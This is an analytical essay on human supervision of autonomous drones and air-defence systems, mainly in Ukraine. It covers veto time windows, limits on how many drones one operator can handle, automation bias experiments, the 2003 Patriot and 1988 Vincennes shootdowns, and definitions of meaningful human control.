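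Some units now plan for losing contact with their drones. *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (Axe, 2026) reports that the medium-range strike drones of Ukraine's special operations forces have backup navigation for when weather, terrain or jamming interrupts the operator's connection. The drone then flies on by map matching and can still reach a fixed target, but the crew can't cancel the attack while the connection is down.

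Russia has flown the V2U, the loitering munition from which it later removed the modem, with different levels of human control. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that on some test flights a person picked the objective and the software handled only the last stretch, while other flights tested whether the software could choose the target itself. The type of drone alone therefore doesn't establish what a person decided. If the account of Ukraine's test near Chasiv Yar is right, the drones there cut their own links, so the loss of the human veto was planned.

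The lost-link rule for most armed drones is not public. Neither Russia nor Ukraine seems to publish the settings for its attack drones, and a crew may be able to change them between flights. An army has more reason to hide a rule to abort than a rule to continue. An enemy who knows that a drone aborts also knows that jamming will protect the target, whereas advertising that it continues may discourage jamming. The publicly known cases may therefore make continuing look more common than it is.

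Wreckage sometimes reveals what armies keep secret, as the unencrypted computers from Zaporizhzhia did, but it often reveals much less. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it harder to check whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible. A recorder on a one-way drone could store the same information, but the explosion would probably destroy the recorder.

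## How much time a supervisor has

A supervisor with a perfect link still needs time to use it. The veto window runs from the moment the supervisor learns of an intended attack to the last moment at which an order to stop would work. Its length is:

time available = (distance ÷ closing speed) − time to abort

Closing speed is the rate at which the gap between weapon and target shrinks. For a parked target it equals the drone's own speed, and for two aircraft meeting head-on it is the sum of both speeds. The time to abort is how long the drone takes to turn far enough away. Within that window, the supervisor has to get through several steps:

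time needed = link delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting

The link delay includes the time the picture takes to reach the supervisor and the time the command takes to reach the drone. The supervisor can veto an action only if the time available is at least as long as the time needed.

### Three engagements

An FPV drone that locks onto a parked lorry from 500 metres away and flies at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour) reaches it in 20 seconds. From 2,000 metres, the longest lock range that NORDA claimed in 2025, it takes 80 seconds.

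A supervisor has much less time when the drone is an interceptor. Ukraine's Litavr interceptor flies at up to 300 kilometres an hour, according to *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* (2026). The propeller-driven Geran-2 reaches 180 kilometres an hour, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian defense firm Skyfall unveils new 'JetKiller' interceptor drone* (2026). If they fly head-on at these speeds, they close at about 130 metres per second, so a gap of 1,000 metres closes in under 8 seconds.

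Makers don't seem to publish abort times, so we assume two seconds. In that time, a drone that can accelerate sideways at about 1 g can move about 20 metres off its path.

For the human steps, the closest research concerns automated cars, whose drivers sometimes have to take back control after looking away. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands* gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds across studies for drivers to grasp what is happening around them. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) put it at about 7 seconds for drivers whose eyes were elsewhere. Another second to decide and press a button makes 8 seconds of attention. With a link delay of two seconds, the low end of CSIS's estimate for FPV drones, the supervisor needs 10 seconds in all:

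| Engagement | Time to impact | Time available | Time needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone, lock at 500 m | 20 s | 18 s | 10 s | 8 s |
| FPV drone, lock at 2,000 m | 80 s | 78 s | 10 s | 68 s |
| Interceptor, lock at 1,000 m | 7.5 s | 5.5 s | 10 s | −4.5 s |

On these assumptions, the supervisor can veto either FPV attack but not the interception. A supervisor who is already watching the interceptor's video might understand the scene in 3 seconds, which would cut the total to 6 seconds, still slightly too long for a veto. If the link were also almost instant, the total would be 4 seconds, which would leave time for a veto.

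Understanding can take longer than 7 seconds. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct where the cars were and how fast they were moving. Participants' placement of the cars stopped improving once scenes lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A drone's supervisor might see quickly that a bus is near the lorry, but need much longer to judge whether the bus will reach it before the drone does. The comparison with driving is loose, because a supervisor may have only one vehicle to assess but often has a worse picture.

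A longer lock range gives the supervisor more time to notice a mistake in the original choice of target, but it doesn't help with anything that changes late in the flight. A supervisor who has to look up and take in the scene needs 10 seconds, and the abort takes another two. The FPV drone flies 300 metres in those 12 seconds. If a child runs up to the lorry when the drone is closer than that, the supervisor will be too late, whether the lock began at 500 metres or 2,000.

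### One supervisor and several drones

If several drones attack at once, the supervisor has to divide their attention among them. Suppose each attack takes 8 seconds to check and all of them fall within the same 20 seconds. The 2 seconds of link delay and 2 seconds for the abort leave 16 seconds, just enough for one person to check two attacks. If the delay is 3 seconds, there is time to check only one.

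Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person must spend on it before leaving it alone again. If a loitering munition flies by itself for 592 seconds and then needs 8 seconds of checking, its fan-out, the number one person can supervise, is 75. But if all 75 find targets within the same 20 seconds, the supervisor can check only two in that time. The fan-out formula describes an average workload and assumes that the robots need attention one at a time.

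It also assumes that the robots are alike and work independently, and that the operator attends to each one as soon as it needs help. Interaction time is assumed to stay the same as the team grows, but Olsen and Wood explain in *Fan-out* why it probably rises. Before solving a robot's problem and giving it a command, the operator has to work out which robot needs attention and recall what it was doing, and both steps take longer with more robots.

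Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so a drone may have to wait while the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. If a drone has a neglect time of 50 seconds and an interaction time of 10, the original formula gives a fan-out of 6, but an average wait of 15 seconds reduces it to 3.

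Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. Accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. The prediction still fell by 36 per cent in a highly automated version that called on the operator only for exceptions. That version resembles on-the-loop supervision, so removing routine approvals doesn't ensure that operators notice when a drone needs them. They also cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

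Later studies disagree about whether the basic formula is too high or too low. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the two most common versions both overestimate how many robots people can handle. They attribute this to operators misjudging how long they can safely leave a robot alone. By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest workable team is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. It based this on mathematics and simulations, including a survey task in which the order of service affected how much ground the robots covered. A survey robot loses little by waiting its turn, but a drone diving on a lorry cannot wait, so the lower estimate is the safer guide for attacks.

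People also protect the most urgent task at the expense of others. In NASA's *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 16 pilots each controlled one, three or five simulated drones, with a system that warned them of approaching aircraft. Even with five drones, they kept a safe distance from other traffic, but they carried out the mission far less efficiently. If several drones attack at the same moment, every check is urgent, so the supervisor can't free up time by neglecting less important tasks.

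### How approval and veto fail under overload

Requiring approval and relying on a veto fail in different ways when too many attacks arrive together. With 8 seconds per check, one supervisor and a window of 20 seconds, the results are:

| Simultaneous attacks | Approval required: last answer comes after | Veto only: attacks nobody has checked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 s | 0 |
| 5 | 40 s | 3 |
| 10 | 80 s | 8 |
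| 20 | 160 s | 18 |

When drones propose more attacks than the supervisor can check in time, attacks that need approval are delayed. The delay does little harm if the targets are parked lorries and the drones have enough battery to circle, but it may be too long against an incoming missile. If the supervisor has only a veto, attacks go ahead on time, including those the supervisor hasn't checked. If one proposed attack in ten is wrong, a batch of 20 contains two wrong ones on average, and a supervisor who checks two at random will usually catch neither.

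Software could put the attacks with the lowest confidence scores at the front of the supervisor's queue. This helps when the software's mistakes get low scores, but not when they get high ones.

An army can also stagger its attacks so that it needs fewer supervisors. Ten attacks in 20 seconds need five supervisors. If the drones arrive 12 seconds apart instead, one supervisor can check them all and is busy 67 per cent of the time, just under the level at which performance drops. But staggered attacks give the people under attack time to scatter or shoot back.

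Another solution is to make each drone wait to attack until the supervisor has opened its video. That stops unchecked attacks, but it also makes the veto much like an approval, with the same delays.

### Faster drones, shorter windows

Engagements in the air war over Ukraine are getting shorter. Russia launched about 450 drones with speeds of 240 to 500 kilometres an hour in June 2026 and about 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military figures in Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*. Rozouvan (2026), in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*, quotes a Ukrainian air force spokesman who said that propeller versions still outnumbered jet-powered ones overall. The Geran-5 cruises at 450 to 600 kilometres an hour, according to Ukrainian military intelligence figures relayed by austereaero in the newsletter article *The Shahed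 Is Evolving*.

Defenders' time to respond seems to have fallen much faster than drone speeds have risen. UNN's *Russian jet-powered UAVs are making Ukraine’s mobile air defense teams ineffective* (2026), which summarises The Times, reports that mobile gun crews have about 60 seconds to respond to an older Shahed but only about 6 for a jet drone. The increase in speed from 180 to 500 kilometres an hour should alone cut 60 seconds to about 22.

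One possible explanation is that crews need a fixed amount of time to prepare. Suppose a Geran-2 is in view for 84 seconds and the crew spends 24 of them finding it and aiming. That leaves 60 seconds. A jet drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers the same distance in 30 seconds, which leaves 6. These numbers are chosen to fit, but they show how a fixed delay magnifies the effect of speed.

A faster drone also leaves a supervisor less time to veto a strike, while the time the supervisor needs to decide stays the same. If the FPV drone that locked on at 500 metres flew at 50 metres per second instead of 25, it would arrive in 10 seconds instead of 20. A supervisor who needs 12 seconds would then be 2 seconds too late, instead of having 8 seconds to spare.

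For interceptors, the direction of approach matters as much as speed. Skyfall says its JetKiller interceptor reaches 370 kilometres an hour. The developers of SPYS, another interceptor, claim 480, according to UA.News' *The new SPYS drone will be capable of reaching speeds* (2026). At these maximum speeds, the encounters look like this:

| Encounter | Closing speed | Time from 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|
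| Litavr chases a Geran-2 | 33 m/s | 30 s |
| Litavr meets a Geran-2 head-on | 133 m/s | 7.5 s |
| JetKiller meets a jet drone flying at 500 km/h head-on | 242 m/s | 4.1 s |
| SPYS meets a Geran-5 flying at 600 km/h head-on | 300 m/s | 3.3 s |

An interceptor can't catch a faster drone from behind, so it has to meet the drone head-on or wait for it to slow down. Litavr's makers say it can lock on from up to 2 kilometres away in good weather, which would double the times in the table. Even then, a head-on SPYS attack on a Geran-5 would leave the supervisor less than 7 seconds.

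### What speed forces an army to automate

Speed is the strongest reason to automate steering. In July, Ukraine's military invited manufacturers to test new interceptors for use against jet drones. Reuters quoted two people familiar with the exercise as saying that many of the interceptors were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometres an hour, and that some crashed. The Insider (2026) reports that crews often fly interceptors from hundreds of kilometres away, which can make control harder by adding link delay to the pilot's reaction time.

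Even so, people manage some fast engagements by hand. Yuriy Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, said that both automated and manually piloted interceptors had already succeeded in head-on attacks, although a Ukrainian drone industry source told Reuters that these would require AI targeting. Cherevashenko also called remote guidance the main danger of Russia's jet drones. Officials and analysts think an operator manually guided the one that hit the office of the head of Ukraine's security service in September. A building is much easier to steer towards than another aircraft, but even at the drone's speed, software wasn't needed to choose the target.

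The target is usually chosen earlier, when there is more time. A jet drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour takes more than three and a half minutes to cover 30 kilometres, the JetKiller's advertised range. If radar follows it over that distance, a crew can decide to attack it well before the last few seconds. Litavr's operator visually confirms the target and presses an "Intercept" button. The drone then steers itself, but the operator can still control its thrust or detonate it. SPYS can reportedly take off, fly to the area, detect the target and home in on it with little help, but a person can assign the target before launch.

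Large raids strain this arrangement more than fast drones do on their own. Ukraine has over a thousand trained interceptor crews, according to Reuters. In May, Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones, the highest monthly total cited in The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026), or about seven or eight per crew that month. But UNN reports that Russia launched about 800 jet drones in four days at the end of August, mostly towards Kyiv. Crews elsewhere in the country could do little about those. If more drones arrive at once than the local crews can handle, letting software assign targets may be the only way to engage them all.

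Letting an interceptor finish an attack that nobody can veto is easier to defend than letting a drone that attacks people do the same, because the interceptor's intended target has no crew and may kill people on the ground if it isn't stopped. Russian attacks on 20 August killed 15 people overnight and two more in Kyiv during the day, according to The Kyiv Independent. Ukraine stopped about 55 per cent of jet drones in September, according to austereaero. The Kyiv Independent reports that interception rates had peaked at around 95 per cent when most of the drones had propellers.

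An interceptor that attacks any fast object could still hit a crewed aircraft. Ukraine now relies heavily on crewed military aircraft to chase jet drones, and Reuters reports that a missile shortage increasingly forces their pilots to use cannons at close range. An air force can reduce the risk of hitting these aircraft by deciding before a raid to keep them and the interceptors in separate areas. Debris can also kill people below, so the location of an interception matters too.

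### Attacks with minutes or hours to spare

Many attacks on ground targets allow plenty of time for supervision. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes about five and a half hours to reach a refinery 1,000 kilometres away, and planners choose the refinery before launch. People can spend hours checking the target, even though the final dive lasts only seconds.

Hunting for vehicles can also be slow. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes medium-range drones that loiter over long, lightly guarded stretches of road and wait for supply convoys. A convoy driving at 50 kilometres an hour takes 36 minutes to cover 30 kilometres of open road. An operator with a working link could study the video for a minute and still attack. Waiting is risky, because the convoy may turn off or air defences may find the drone, but the operator has much more time than the 4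 seconds available before two aircraft collide.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between time pressure inherent in a situation and time pressure that commanders create. Its example of inherent pressure is a nuclear missile attack, since a missile usually arrives in less than 30 minutes. Faster warning software is supposed to give leaders more of that time, but they may have to spend all of it checking whether the alarm is real. The same could happen with a drone that recommends targets quickly but gives its operator no easy way to verify them.

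They give Israel's reported use of AI to propose targets in Gaza, with its 20-second reviews, as an example of pressure created by commanders. Anonymous sources said that the number of proposed targets had grown from 50 a year to 100 a day and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. At 20 seconds each, 100 reviews take about 33 minutes. One reviewer working an eight-hour day could have given each target almost five minutes. The figures come from separate news reports and may not describe the same team, but they suggest that the reviews were short more because of staffing and priorities than because the targets moved quickly.

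A legal minimum decision time would be one way to stop commanders from shortening decisions unnecessarily. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US policy group ARI, proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Systems that intercept incoming munitions would be exempt because they must act before the munitions hit, and commanders could waive the rule when operations required it. The proposal draws partly on driving research, which found that people need at least about three seconds to gain even basic awareness and benefit from more time up to about seven seconds.

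A five-second minimum would prevent an instant click but wouldn't allow a thorough check. A two-second link delay would leave the supervisor only three seconds for everything else. A much longer minimum would have little downside for a drone loitering above a slow convoy. The minimum also doesn't help a supervisor who can only veto and spends the whole five seconds checking another drone.

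## How people perform when they supervise fast weapons

A supervisor with enough time to judge an attack may still judge it wrongly. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. Attention also fades during a long watch. Psychologists have studied these problems mostly in people who have never operated a weapon, but official inquiries have found similar mistakes behind real shootdowns.

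### Following wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails, and practised on five pictures. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more pictures, with some features hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly chose whether each recommendation was right or wrong.

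Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge may encourage too much trust, although some of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. Participants also identified only 53 per cent of the practice pictures correctly, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose little by following advice.

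In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, which participants could check against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent. The paper's headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice pictures right against 52 per cent for the comparison group, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after the analysis adjusted for this.

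Cadets are future officers, not trained operators. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and people who choose a military academy may differ from others even before training. The result is consistent with training reducing automation bias but doesn't prove it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This probably overstates algorithm aversion, because the figure seems to include every round in which the advice was right and the participant didn't change their answer. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice would have been correct in about 260 of them. If the cadets were as accurate as they had been during practice, they had already given the right answer in about 200 of those 260 rounds and had no reason to change it.

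*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which people deferred to the machine far more. In the first experiment, 135 people played drone operators. They saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot, which had warned that it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed with the answer at random.

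When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. They also reversed their decision on whether to fire a missile in 62 per cent of these cases. The cadets could check the advice they received against a picture and a guide, but Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, which may explain much of the difference. A drone supervisor with clear live video is more like the cadets. The soldier in the earlier example, who had to approve a command post as a target without an explanation, had even less to check than Holbrook's participants. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't model real military procedures.

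Experience with the task also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias. Five of those nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks that matched their work.

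### Long watches and many screens

A supervisor may also miss a problem because nothing has happened for hours. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* reports that when he had people watch a radar-like display for rare signals, their detection rate dropped markedly within the first half-hour. Many later studies have found the same decline.

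Air traffic controllers do a similar job, in shifts that regularly exceed six hours. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* reports that controllers can become less alert when traffic is light and respond more slowly when automation handles routine tasks. A person who watches autonomous drones and intervenes only occasionally faces both conditions.

Software can help tired people find targets, but it may not help them judge how far to trust what they find. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested American service members formally trained to search sonar images for threats on the seabed. This is the only experiment described here whose participants had trained for the task as part of their military job. The 36 people in the final analysis stayed awake for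 more than 24 hours and searched in four sessions. In three of the sessions, software highlighted possible threats, but it missed some and raised some false alarms.

As the participants grew more tired, their accuracy held steady, but they trusted the software less and their confidence became a less reliable sign of whether they were right. The change in confidence matters because the navy uses operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy a threat. The experiment doesn't show that the software prevented a loss of accuracy, because the only session without it took place while the participants were still alert.

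Adding drones divides the operator's remaining attention. *FleetScape* (2026) points out that many control systems spread camera feeds, status data and maps over separate views, so the operator must work out how they fit together. That may make it harder to notice when a drone needs help, which was the main problem in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation.

### From the laboratory to combat

In the aircraft tests, the advice was wrong about half the time. A fielded system might be wrong once in a hundred times, which would give its operators much less practice at spotting mistakes. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The tests may therefore understate automation bias among operators of a reliable system.

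Experiments also can't reproduce the danger of combat. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on Ukraine, describes a brigade that reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in one week. Fear might make survivors check more carefully or fire sooner, and a survey that gives participants bonus points can't show which. Laboratory studies can identify conditions that make errors more likely, such as having no way to check the advice, but they don't measure error rates in combat.

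Accident investigations describe real crews under real pressure, but they start from a disaster and rarely record how often other crews handled the same situation correctly.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

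On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder for an identification code and got no reply, so the Patriot crew fired. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide. That is several times the 10 seconds a drone's supervisor needed in the earlier calculation, but the crew lacked the information that would have corrected the mistake.

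The British board of inquiry thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew. The Patriot battery was also missing the codes for a second identification mode, and much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew couldn't see the wider air picture, which would probably have shown that the aircraft was friendly. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

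The inquiry called the crew fully trained, while FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, called them newly trained. Both may be true, since the training itself was part of the problem. It covered generic threats instead of Iraq's, and didn't teach crews to identify false alarms.

Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders then put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. Later, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers back to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the officer's batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. There was no missile to hit, but the interceptor's own seeker found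 a US Navy F/A-18.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned about automatic mode in 1992 and has an interest in being proved right, but the other inquiries support much of his criticism. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators learned to trust its software. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

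The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Patriots engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged at least eight of those engagements successful. With so many coalition flights, even a very low false-alarm rate could produce a few fatal mistakes, as with the civilian vehicles in the earlier example.

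### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. They had misidentified the airliner themselves, without a machine identifying it for them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used, and flew towards it. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

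One operator picked up a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the airliner was an F-14. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the receiver set to the airfield's distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Another crew member then reported several times that the airliner was descending, as an attacker might, but the ship's recordings show that it was climbing through 12,000 feet.

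Navy medical specialists suggested that "scenario fulfillment" might explain the false reports. Someone who is convinced that an attack has begun may unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have read the true altitude on his console, but he relied on what his colleagues told him.

Senior commanders disagreed about how much the reported descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably didn't settle the decision, because the aircraft was still approaching and hadn't answered any warnings. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. The Navy was judging its own crew and found nobody culpable, but this part of its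 investigation is more credible because its recordings contradicted what the crew remembered.

The official investigation doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' claim that the shootdown is an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the result. Crowe wrote that Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft and that people had to make that judgement. The crew misread or ignored accurate measurements, but Aegis hadn't made an identification for them to reject.

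The inquiries found problems at every stage between the sensors and the order to fire:

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Software classified an aircraft as a missile; the aircraft's transponder probably failed | Interference created a false missile track | Sensors recorded the flight correctly |
| Interface | No wider air picture | Readying a launcher in automatic mode made it fire | The large shared screens didn't show altitude in real time |
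| Training | Crews learned to trust the system, not to look for false alarms | The officer didn't know or forgot which mode the batteries were in | An inexperienced officer held a key air-defence post |
| Doctrine | Broad missile criteria and weak self-defence rules | Standby launchers combined with automatic mode | Commanders could fire before an attacker did |

### Reviewing targets in Ukraine and Gaza

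Little comparable evidence has come out of the current wars. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage, and that people still validate the targets. It also warns that exhausted analysts may approve recommendations they can't properly check. The article gives no approval rates and quotes no one who reviews the targets.

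Checking 12,000 targets at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours, which 25 people could do in a 40-hour week, so the number of targets alone doesn't make careful review impossible. But the targets won't arrive evenly, and according to the article, Ukrainian front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have.

The best-known claim of hasty review is a report that reviewers spent 20 seconds checking each of Lavender's recommendations in Gaza. The Israeli military responds that its analysts examine targets independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, also think the claim was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected how much certainty commanders required before a strike.

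These explanations can overlap, because a commander who accepts less certainty also gives the same staff more targets to review. But they differ on who was mainly at fault. If reviewers had time and didn't use it, better training might help. If commanders accepted a high risk of error, a reviewer could follow the rules carefully and still approve an attack on a civilian. Records of how long each review took and how many targets reviewers rejected could help settle the dispute, but Israel doesn't seem to have published any.

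Software can also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting system, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. This doesn't show whether 20 people catch as many errors.

### Remedies that people have tried

The Army changed its training after the Patriot shootdowns. Trainees now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses had not become much longer and that crews rotated out before they became truly proficient. The same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. He concluded that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably. The Defense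 Science Board, by contrast, had recommended giving operators more control, which helps only if they are skilled enough to use it.

What people are told about a system's testing also affects how much they trust it. The West Point cadets changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from an adviser described as having "extensive testing and training", and after 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. But all the advice in their experiment was right or wrong at random, so the adviser described as better tested was no more accurate. Such a description helps a drone crew only if the tests resembled the conditions they are fighting in.

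Better interfaces can make supervisors feel more aware of what is happening. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored an autonomous ground vehicle and a drone for hazards. They rated their awareness higher with touch signals, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual signals alone, and their workload didn't increase. The study was small, and supervisors who feel more aware don't necessarily stop more mistakes.

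A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people question the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that demand a lot of mental effort can instead increase misplaced trust. One way to encourage independent checking is to have people give their own answer before they see the machine's. The aircraft tests did this, but no group saw the machine's answer first, so there is no comparison for measuring how much answering first helped.

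Keeping the launchers on standby forced a delay before firing, but the F/A-18 shootdown shows how such a delay can fail. It allowed a second look only if an officer knew that an order to get ready would also be an order to fire. Afterwards the Air Force took over approval of every Patriot shot. Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but no more ballistic missiles arrived either, so the new rule was never tested in the hardest case, a missile attack. Hawley points out that such an attack often leaves too little time to ask for permission.

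A second reviewer helps most when the two people judge separately. Suppose each reviewer catches 80 per cent of wrong targets. If their errors are independent, together they miss 4 per cent, but if the second always copies the first, they still miss 20 per cent. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the false report of a descent, and it isn't clear that they reached that conclusion independently.

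The Cipher Brief proposes limiting the number of priority alerts each person receives and treating approval rates near 100 per cent as a warning sign. Neither proposal comes with test results. A high approval rate could also mean the software is very accurate. To tell the difference, a unit could plant known mistakes among the recommendations and count how many its reviewers catch.

### Errors people make without a machine

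Supporters of automation can reply that people make plenty of mistakes on their own. The cadets misidentified 23 per cent of the practice pictures with no time limit and nothing hidden. In 2003 an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. A fair test would compare people alone, software alone and the two together. None of these studies makes that comparison with trained crews and an aid of realistic accuracy.

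Adding a person doesn't always improve accuracy. Suppose software classifies 100 objects and gets five wrong. If a reviewer corrects three of those errors but also overrules four correct answers, the total rises to six errors.

The kind of error matters as well as the total. If the reviewer can only refuse an attack, the four bad corrections are missed targets, and the three good ones may have saved civilians or friendly soldiers. That trade-off is easier to accept when the targets are lorries than when they are incoming missiles.

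## What makes human control meaningful

No supervisor judges every attack correctly, so a workable standard of supervision can't require perfection. The best-known candidate is "meaningful human control", under which people need to know enough about an attack, and have enough time and power over it, to be responsible for it. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) noted that the idea had wide support among governments, but they didn't agree on what it meant. Campaigners, philosophers and lawyers have proposed several definitions, which lead to different verdicts on a drone that jamming has cut off from its operator.

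### Control over individual attacks

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article requiring states to review new weapons. In 2013 the British government promised that people would always control its weapons. But a Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on the strength of its own sensors. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded by demanding meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements:

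- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for proposing a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there.
- Action: an operator does something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

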